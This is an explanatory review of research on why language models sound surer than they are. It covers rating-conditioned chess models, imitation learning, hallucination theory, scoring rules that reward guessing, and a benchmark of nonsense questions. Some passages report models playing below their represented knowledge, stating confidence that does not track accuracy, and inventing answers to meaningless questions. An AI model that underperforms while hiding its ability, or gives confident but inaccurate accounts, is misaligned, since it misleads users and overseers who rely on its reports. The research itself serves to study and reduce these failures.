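Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action does not have its usual result, $\alpha$ is the share of training runs that earned the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The limit assumes unlimited training data, a model that can represent whatever the data show, and a requested return that decreases as rewards come in.

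If actions always have the same result, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model achieves what the user requested, provided that some training runs achieved it too. This was true of the walker in *Decision Transformer*, where a step along a given path always led to the same point. In a ten-step task where one action in a thousand has an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 0.4 out of a possible 10 if half the training runs achieved the requested return. If only one run in a thousand achieved it, the limit is about 100, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10. Successes that rare may all have been due to chance.

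Asking for exceptional results is therefore riskier than asking for good ones. Rarity causes problems even when luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a simple task with fixed outcomes in which high returns become so much rarer as the task gets longer that the number of training runs needed grows tenfold for every two extra steps. They also show that return conditioning can't, in general, combine the good opening of one run with the good ending of another, which some other reinforcement learning methods can do.

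Paster and colleagues give a more general condition. A model trained in this way can achieve a goal reliably only if

$$P(\text{next situation} \mid \text{history}, \text{goal reached}) = P(\text{next situation} \mid \text{history})$$

Learning that a run reached the goal must not reveal how chance events turned out. The gamble violates this condition because it wins every time in the runs that earned 1 but only half the time in reality.

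They fix this by changing the label. They train a model to sort runs into groups so that knowing a run's group reveals nothing about its luck, then label each run with the average return of its group. In the gamble, all the runs that made the same choice could form one group. On a scale where the best possible average is 1, the new labels raised the best result from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gamble. The best result also rose from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four, against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

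The same remedy would help with written forecasts. A tag on every forecast that came true would also mark some by Tetlock's hedgehogs, who can be right by luck when they call something certain. Tagging each forecast with its author's average accuracy over several hundred questions would be a much better measure of skill.

### Ratings and moves in chess

A chess player's Elo rating is a label of this kind. It goes up with wins and down with losses, by amounts that depend on the opponent's strength, and over many games good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Chess programs can also grade every move, so researchers can check whether a model conditioned on a high rating plays better.

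*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes one way to supply the rating. Its model, Allie, reads a game as a sequence of moves preceded by both players' ratings. One marker stands for a rating of 500 (a beginner) and another for 3000 (a top professional). Allie's developers blend the two for ratings in between, so a player rated 1750 gets an equal mixture.

A label that tracks results helps only if the model learns to use it. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a model trained on chess games and writing about chess. The model was good at finding checkmates, but changing the rating in the prompt barely changed the quality of its moves. The paper suggests that the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings.

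A model can also infer a chess player's strength without any label. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal state. The probe was much better at distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 when it used a trained model than when it used one with random parameters. The paper's explanation is that estimating a player's skill helps the model predict the next move. Similarly, a base model infers from a few chatty sentences that the text comes from Reddit.

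*UniMaia* (2026) also states the rating in ordinary sentences. Its prompts introduce a player with a username, a rating and an opening, and one describes a beginner who "confidently plays as White". The model is generally better at predicting what higher-rated players did, but strong players are more consistent and therefore easier to predict, so this result doesn't show that a higher rating makes the model play better.

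Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a model trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes. They changed only the rating, keeping the model and board position fixed. Maia-2 chose the best move 14% of the time with a rating below 1200, 62% between 1400 and 1599, and 89% between 1800 and 1999. The positions came from a set of over a million that the researchers selected because Maia-2 blunders in them at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. The figures therefore exaggerate the rating label's effect in an ordinary game, but they clearly show that it can change the quality of the moves.

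Jiao and colleagues then tested whether Maia-2 represents the position less accurately when it plays as a beginner. They trained probes to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner and leaves its queen open to capture, its internal state usually still encodes the threat.

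A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also modified the model. They retrained Maia-2 to produce the best move, changing only the final layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. The retrained layer could have learned some chess itself, since it was trained on the right answers. However, a layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating kept most of the improvement on states from lower ratings. Amplifying internal features linked to the relevant threats, without retraining anything, raised the share to 43%, compared with 16% for features chosen at random.

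The rating thus seems to change how Maia-2 uses what it has learned much more than what it represents about the board. With a beginner's rating, the model uses only part of the information it has, so its poor play is weak evidence of ignorance. A high rating lets the model use skill it already gained in training. This worked in Maia-2 because the ratings reflected results and the model had learned to connect them with moves. Jiao and colleagues chose chess partly because proficiency and the relevant knowledge are both hard to measure in ordinary language, where a fluent model playing a novice may also draw on things the novice wouldn't know.

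## Why an imitator sounds surer than it is

Users are more likely to want a model to play someone who knows more than it does, such as a paediatrician, than to play a beginner. In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that behaviour cloning makes a model overconfident when it imitates someone who knows more. Behaviour cloning means collecting demonstrations and training a model to give them as high a probability as possible. Fine-tuning on dialogues with good replies is one example. Pre-training is in effect behaviour cloning too, with human writing as the demonstrations.

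### Guessing what the expert knew

Suppose an expert answers a question $x$ and also knows some further fact $h$ that the question doesn't contain. The imitator sees only $x$, so it can't learn to respond to $h$. The best it can do is match how often experts give each answer $a$, averaged over the values that $h$ might have:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(a \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Here $P(a \mid x, h)$ is the probability that an expert who knows $h$ gives answer $a$, and $P(h \mid x)$ is the probability of $h$ given the question. Drawing an answer from this sum is the same as drawing a value of $h$ from $P(h \mid x)$ and then writing what an expert who had observed that value would write, so the imitator writes as if it had observed $h$ when it has only guessed it.

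Take a question with four possible answers. The expert knows which is right and states it flatly. The imitator's information makes A 40% likely and B, C and D 20% likely each, and these probabilities are calibrated. It therefore answers "It's A" 40% of the time and gives each of the others 20% of the time. Its chance of being right is

$$0.4 \times 0.4 + 3 \times (0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.28$$

The imitator never hedges and is right 28% of the time. A calibrated speaker with the same information would pick A and say "about 40%".

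The training has worked as designed. A model that said "about 40%" would have scored worse in training, because no expert wrote that. The model's probabilities still reflect the uncertainty, so a user who asked the question a hundred times would get answer A about forty times. But a user who asks once gets a single answer with no sign of doubt. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer would raise its accuracy to 40% without changing its tone.

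Gao points out that the same thing happens even when the imitator has all the expert's information, if the expert can work out more from it. Someone who multiplies well in her head rarely uses a calculator, and a model that learned from her will use one just as rarely, even if it multiplies badly.

An imitator can also sound less sure than it could be. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't know the answer and writes "I'm not sure, maybe C", choosing the letter at random. An imitator that could have worked out the correct answer, A, will still say it isn't sure and will be right a quarter of the time. Its hedge matches the accuracy of its answers but understates what it could have told the user. Gao thinks this case is less dangerous, though it can lead people to underestimate a model, much as Maia-2's moves at a beginner's rating do.

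### Experts who never have to ask

An imitator also copies how rarely an expert looks for information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved the averaging result for agents that move around simulated worlds. In one example, the goal lies at the left or right end of a corridor, and the student can see only the squares near it. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. The imitator instead steps left or right at random until an end comes into view, because the teacher never had to search and so never showed how.

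In another example, the first of four doors gives 1 point but opens only with a code. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and the other two each lose 2. The good door changes every round. A teacher who knows which door is good opens it at once. The imitator copies this without knowing which door is good, so it picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point per round on average. It could have learned the code and earned 1 point every round.

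A doctor's letter of advice similarly contains no questions about symptoms, because the doctor has already examined the child. A model trained on such letters will learn to give advice without asking. Developers can add whatever information they think the model needs, but Gao stresses that if they forget something, the model fills the gap with a guess and gives no sign of it.

### Taking a guess as evidence

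*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what a model predicts after it has guessed. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of these games. Without the expert's information, the model reasonably picks a box at random. But in every record, the expert found the prize, so once the model has opened a box, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is still one half.

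Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, as it would be if the expert had acted. The same happens in the four-answer example if the model has just written "It's B":

$$P(h = \text{B} \mid x, a = \text{B}) = \frac{1 \times 0.2}{0.2} = 1$$

Only an expert who knew that B was right would have written that, so the model continues as if B were certain. If the user then asks for reasons, the model tends to give the reasons that someone who knew would give. This may partly explain why a false answer can come with a fluent and consistent explanation.

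The mathematical fix is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which gives no evidence about what came before it. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. They show three runs of twenty rounds for each of two kinds of imitator. The kind that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the kind that treated them as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three.

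To train a model this way, developers let it act and then have the expert show what she would have done at that point. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that a model learning on its own attempts can eventually match the expert's average performance if events reveal the hidden context and early mistakes can be repaired. But this requires an available expert, and nearly all of a language model's training text is recordings. Ortega and colleagues show that recordings alone are not enough in general, because they don't show what the expert knew. They also note that the delusion fades when the conversation makes the hidden information clear. Their evidence is theory and a toy simulation, so it doesn't tell us how much of a chatbot's overconfidence comes from this delusion.

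### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

If Gao is right, training a model to state facts it doesn't know will teach it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions about people and places. They first asked the model each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

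The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had picked up few of them. With longer training, it learned them and got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3 \times (\text{known share learned}) - 8.3 \times (\text{unknown share learned})$$

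Accuracy is in percentage points on new questions, and each share is a fraction of the training set. The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known before. After long training on unknown facts only, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. The damage spread to other kinds of question too. For example, learning unfamiliar locations made answers about the founders of companies less reliable.

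This fits the idea that the model learned to answer without grounds, but accuracy alone can't show what it learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer more direct evidence in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C. When all four letters were equally common as answers to the unfamiliar training questions, its predictions moved towards an even split among the four.

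The model had learned what answers to hard questions tend to look like and fell back on producing something similar. Similarly, when the answer should be a name, a model gives a plausible one, stated as flatly as the names in its training set.

There may be a second cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, the names in them become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Some of the errors that Gekhman and colleagues counted could be newly learned names appearing in the wrong context. Misplaced names wouldn't explain the drift towards B and C.

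### Models trained to copy ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning smaller, openly available models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, drawn from about 50,000 ChatGPT dialogues that users had shared online and some 37,000 answers from other public sources.

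About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated the best imitation model's answer as equal or better about 70% of the time. The imitation was close to ChatGPT on outward measures. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| | LLaMA before | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
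|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Training on ChatGPT dialogues did not, however, improve scores on factual tests. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, ChatGPT scored 31%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before the training and 15% after, and the 7-billion one fell from 17% to 10%. Scores on coding and general knowledge tests didn't improve either. Using a larger base model raised scores, but adding more dialogues didn't. In one printed example, the imitation model's explanation of the difference between two reinforcement learning methods has an overview, a list and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT's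 does, but Gudibande and colleagues judge it completely inaccurate.

The crowd workers who rated the answers missed such errors partly because they were not specialists. The researchers had removed coding prompts because the raters couldn't judge them reliably, but many of the remaining answers were also hard to check. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the raters'.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the mismatch between chatty training text and a test that requires short answers, so the scores don't prove Gao's argument. When they trained the models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, the scores rose to 22% and 27%. So few examples can't have contained much of what the test covered. The models probably learned to give brief answers from what they already knew, so imitating a better-informed teacher can still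 draw out knowledge. Some of ChatGPT's good conduct carried over too, since the imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models.

### Copying written-out reasoning

Later work has overturned the broader lesson that imitation transfers only style. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the step-by-step reasoning of its much larger R1 model, a process called distillation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model scored 54.8% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a related model of the same size without that training. The comparison is rough because the starting models and test procedures differ,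 but AIME answers are numbers, so a confident tone can't make a wrong answer count as correct.

The formula for the imitator's average may explain why this works better than copying ChatGPT's finished answers. A worked solution shows much of $h$. Each step depends mostly on earlier steps, which the student can see, so the student can learn to take the step instead of guessing the result. Reasoning can't produce an obscure person's birthplace, the kind of fact Natural Questions tests. Better base models and far more training text probably also helped.

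Kim and colleagues also examined reasoning that depends on something the student can't see. They had the distilled DeepSeek model solve problems it usually got wrong, both unaided and with the correct solution in its prompt. With the solution, its score rose from 30% to 98%, and its average response shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8.

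The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses, either all written unaided or all written with the solution in view. Training on the unaided responses left its AIME score almost unchanged, at 51.0%. Training on the others taught the model to write as if it had already seen the answer, and its score fell to 20.2%, even though those responses were all correct.

That result alone doesn't isolate the effect of the hedges, because the aided responses were also much shorter and contained less searching. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* reports a more direct experiment, in which models were trained on their own correct reasoning with the expressions of doubt suppressed. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% in one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% in another. The test has only 30 problems, so the drops are from four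 right answers to two and from five to one. Still, the two results agree. In this kind of reasoning, "wait" often precedes a check that catches a mistake, so the hedge helps the model reach the right answer.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, offers the rule of thumb that extra information for the teacher is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if the student has to assume it. A proof in *PAST* (2026) covers an extreme case in which the extra information is harmless but useless. The task is to write a string of binary digits that are all the same. A teacher who has secretly been given one digit writes it every time and never fails. But when this teacher comments on a student's random attempts, each of its digits looks to the student like a coin toss, so the student learns nothing by imitating it. With ten digits, the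 student still succeeds only about once in 500 attempts.

### What happens to stated confidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, asked models to end each answer with a confidence score. They then trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen a demonstration or other help. Before this training, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on science questions was 89.7%, and its accuracy was 31.0%. After training with one common method, its stated confidence was 97.2% and its accuracy was 49.1%.

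In Zhang and colleagues' table, the training raised stated confidence in every setting, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two shrank. This supports a narrower claim than theirs, which is that the training makes overconfidence worse. The stronger evidence is that stated confidence can stop indicating which answers are right. On tasks that involve using software tools, the same model's stated confidence averaged 99.6% after training, but only 67.6% of its answers were right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6% before training.

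How sure a model sounds is also separate from how its probabilities are spread across possible answers. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that under the usual measure of imitation, the best student matches the average of the teachers it might have had. If four teachers are each certain of a different answer, the student's probabilities are spread across all four, so training can make it less certain in that sense. Zhang and colleagues use a measure that penalizes the student for writing what its teacher wouldn't, which they argue sharpens the probabilities instead. With either measure, the student learns to write "about 40%" only if its teachers wrote such things.

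### Rewards for admitting doubt

Gao's proposed way out is reinforcement learning. A reward depends on how the model's own answers turn out, so bluffing costs it something. Kang and colleagues tried a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A model that is 40% sure expects

$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-3) = -1$$

from answering, so it does better to decline. Answering pays only above 60%. After this training, the model increasingly declined as questions became less familiar. When the researchers changed the reward for declining to −3, guessing became the better choice, and the model guessed.

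So reinforcement learning restores honesty about doubt only if that honesty is rewarded. Gao warned that rewards are hard to specify and that a model will exploit their errors. People who rate answers may favour confident ones. A reward model also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one on true and false claims written by GPT-3.5, some of which the reward model could not verify. It learned that unfamiliar claims often score well, and it overrated them.

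They fixed this by training a second reward model on answers from the base model it was built on. Where that base model lacked knowledge, its answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The share of true facts in short biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plots of books and films, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The better models mostly left out details they would have got wrong.

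The penalty for drift in RLHF is another obstacle. If the imitator gives hedged answers a probability of one in a thousand, switching to them entirely adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ units of drift, and so does switching to any other equally rare way of writing. Gao notes that the penalty applies to an improvement in calibration just as it does to any other change, and he doubts that adjusting its weight would be enough.

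Researchers can also reward calibration directly, for instance by penalising the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time then receives an average penalty of 0.60 if it claims certainty and 0.24 if it claims 40% confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two methods of this kind reached 65.8% and 61.6% accuracy on science questions, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 74.5% and was only slightly worse calibrated. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so others should repeat the comparison.

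### Training on what the model itself knows

If overconfidence comes from copying someone better informed, developers can change the demonstrations to suit the imitator. The simplest way is to leave out facts that the model hasn't learned. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's developers did this when fine-tuning Llama 3. But leaving out too many facts can lower accuracy. Training only on facts that PaLM 2-S always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it sometimes got right gave 43.6%, apparently because the model needed practice in retrieving facts it had only partly learned.

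Another approach is to keep the questions about unknown facts but replace their answers with "I don't know". In Gekhman and colleagues' test, the model then answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

Where the "I don't know" labels go in the training data matters more than how many there are. Kang and colleagues put them on the unfamiliar questions in one training set, and in another used the same number without matching them to familiarity. The model trained on the first set declined more often as questions got harder for it, while the other declined about equally often whatever the question, so users couldn't tell from its refusals which questions it couldn't answer.

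Zhang and colleagues extend this from declining to answer to stating confidence. They have the model attempt each training question several times, then replace the teacher's near-certainty in the demonstration with the model's own success rate, leaving the rest of the teacher's answer unchanged. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence fell from 99.6% to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%. Another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, still stated confidence 8 to 23 points above its accuracy.

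These results come from single answers to questions with a known solution. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on models that carry out long tasks, found no study that tested whether a small distilled model can judge its chance of completing a whole task. Mistakes accumulate over many steps and lead the student into situations its teacher never encountered. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating success from how well a model's attempts agree when no one can check the answers. A model that repeats a mistake in every attempt would then learn to be certain of that mistake.

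## Confident false answers and how often models give them

A language model can come to state guesses as facts by copying people who know more than it does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give another explanation, which applies regardless of who wrote the training text. They asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a different title that sounded like a computer science dissertation, and none had the right title or year.

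Researchers call such answers hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, uses the word when a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that seems easier than writing, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. The test is an even mix of true statements from the training text and false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

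$$\text{false share of output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share misjudged} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of false statements}} \;-\; \delta$$

A model can misclassify statements in two ways, and both lead to false output. It accepts a false statement by giving it more than the threshold probability, so it will sometimes write that statement. If it rejects true statements, part of the training text falls below the threshold. A calibrated model's output then falls below the threshold about as often as the training text does, and most of this below-threshold output must be false because valid statements are so few. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibration in this sense. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, since a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities.

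Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which they can use to tell valid spellings from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

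The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20%. With 100 million training examples, they lower it to about 18%, before subtracting $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20% in this case, so the estimate is close to the best possible.

The false dissertation titles probably sounded right because titles of that form appear throughout the training text, while Kalai's actual title may appear on only a few pages. A model may pick up a doctor's tone before the medical facts for the same reason.

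The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text poorly. Some errors have other causes. Models process text in chunks rather than letters, so counting letters is hard for a model that answers at once. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek's R1 model spelled the word out step by step and correctly counted one.

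The theory also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text has errors and models repeat them. An earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treated only what was in the training documents as true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in this version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

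### What a guess is worth

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

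Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess has an expected score of

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. The same is true at 1% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0.

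| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 |

Guessing pays only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest. One always guesses, and the other answers "I don't know" when it would have to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and errors carry no penalty, the guessing model gets about 72 points and the other gets 60. If each error loses 1 point, the guessing model drops to about 44 and the other still gets 60.

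Some exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because developers would otherwise have to guess how cautious a model should be. Testers could then raise the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often.

Vempala (2025), a co-author of Kalai and colleagues' paper, argues in a talk that post-training destroys calibration because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This fits OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in the paper, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But one model's charts can't show that benchmark scoring was the cause, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether new scoring rules would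 lead developers to release more honest models. The best support for their mechanism comes from Kang and colleagues' experiment with rewards, in which a model learned to decline when errors were penalised more than declining, and to guess when the penalties were equal. Benchmarks are probably not the only pressure towards confident answers, since reward models can also give lower scores to hedged ones.

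### A benchmark that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark in November 2025 that scores a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. Scores on its main index run from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it and declining to answer leaves it unchanged, so a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. This scoring matches the 50% threshold in the table above.

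Only four of 40 models scored above zero at the benchmark's launch, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models ranked high because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's did so because of their accuracy.

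The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25%. In a later ranking from 2026 by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. When Grok 4.20 didn't get a question right, it had usually declined or given an incomplete answer. Among other developers' models, MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the lowest rate, at 25%.

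These questions are deliberately difficult, so the figures overstate how often the models would be wrong in everyday use. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which reports a "Net Score" instead of the old index, and newer scores may not be comparable with these.

### Wording and certainty

A model can also show doubt through its wording. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this when they should. They collected 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing, and had people rate how assertive each sounded. Individual raters' scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average, so people largely agree on what sounds assertive. The researchers used these ratings to train and compare automatic scorers.

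They then had GPT-4 judge political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had checked. For each judgement, they estimated the model's internal certainty, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, and compared this with how assertive its explanation sounded. The automatic assertiveness scores closely tracked people's impressions, but those impressions correlated only weakly with internal certainty, and the automatic scores correlated with it even more weakly. The model's explanations still sounded confident when it was unsure.

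The models in this study are old, and political claims are often hard to settle, so the result may not hold for current models or for simpler questions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which models also used assertive language when they had little internal certainty. In 2026 tests, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when models stated their confidence as a percentage. On some tasks, the stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

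### Questions that make no sense

Sometimes the right response is to reject the question. BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, tests whether models do this by giving them questions that sound professional but mean nothing. Version 2 has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. One legal question is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, a quantity that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system based on it.

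Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, where the tested model rejects the question; partial recognition, where it raises a problem but still goes along with the question; or acceptance, where it answers as if the question made sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Their rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

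| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (several agents working together) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Some of the numbers on Arena's page are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at both 74% and 79%, perhaps for different settings. According to the page, Claude models also hold the top 11 places, with scores down to 74%, but Qwen's 78% would put it among them. These discrepancies are small compared with the range of scores.

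The benchmark's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, had grown to 156 configurations by May 2026. The newest was the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the 55 general questions of version 1, the same model clearly pushed back on only 8 and accepted 27. It therefore accepted 27% of the nonsense questions in version 2 and 49% of those in version 1, but neither figure measures how often it would accept a confused question from an ordinary user.

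### Pushback and longer reasoning

Arena reports that writing out reasoning before answering made most model families outside Anthropic's push back less on meaningless questions. Arena suggests this happens because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the extra reasoning goes into constructing an answer.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, finds a less consistent effect. In 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning settings, more reasoning lowered the score in 11, raised it in 8 and made no significant difference in 6. Across the 18 comparisons that didn't involve Claude, the average drop was only 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some developers' models dropped much more, and Moonshot's fell by an average of 0.273.

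Ashita Orbis attributes much of the effect to response length. With more reasoning, Claude's responses became slightly shorter, while other models' became longer. The judges are told to check whether the answer dominates the pushback, so an objection counts for less when a long answer follows it. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro opened one response with the claim that there was "zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it called the same question magnificent and combined several theories to answer it. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second response, but a user who didn't know the question was meaningless would be worse off with it.

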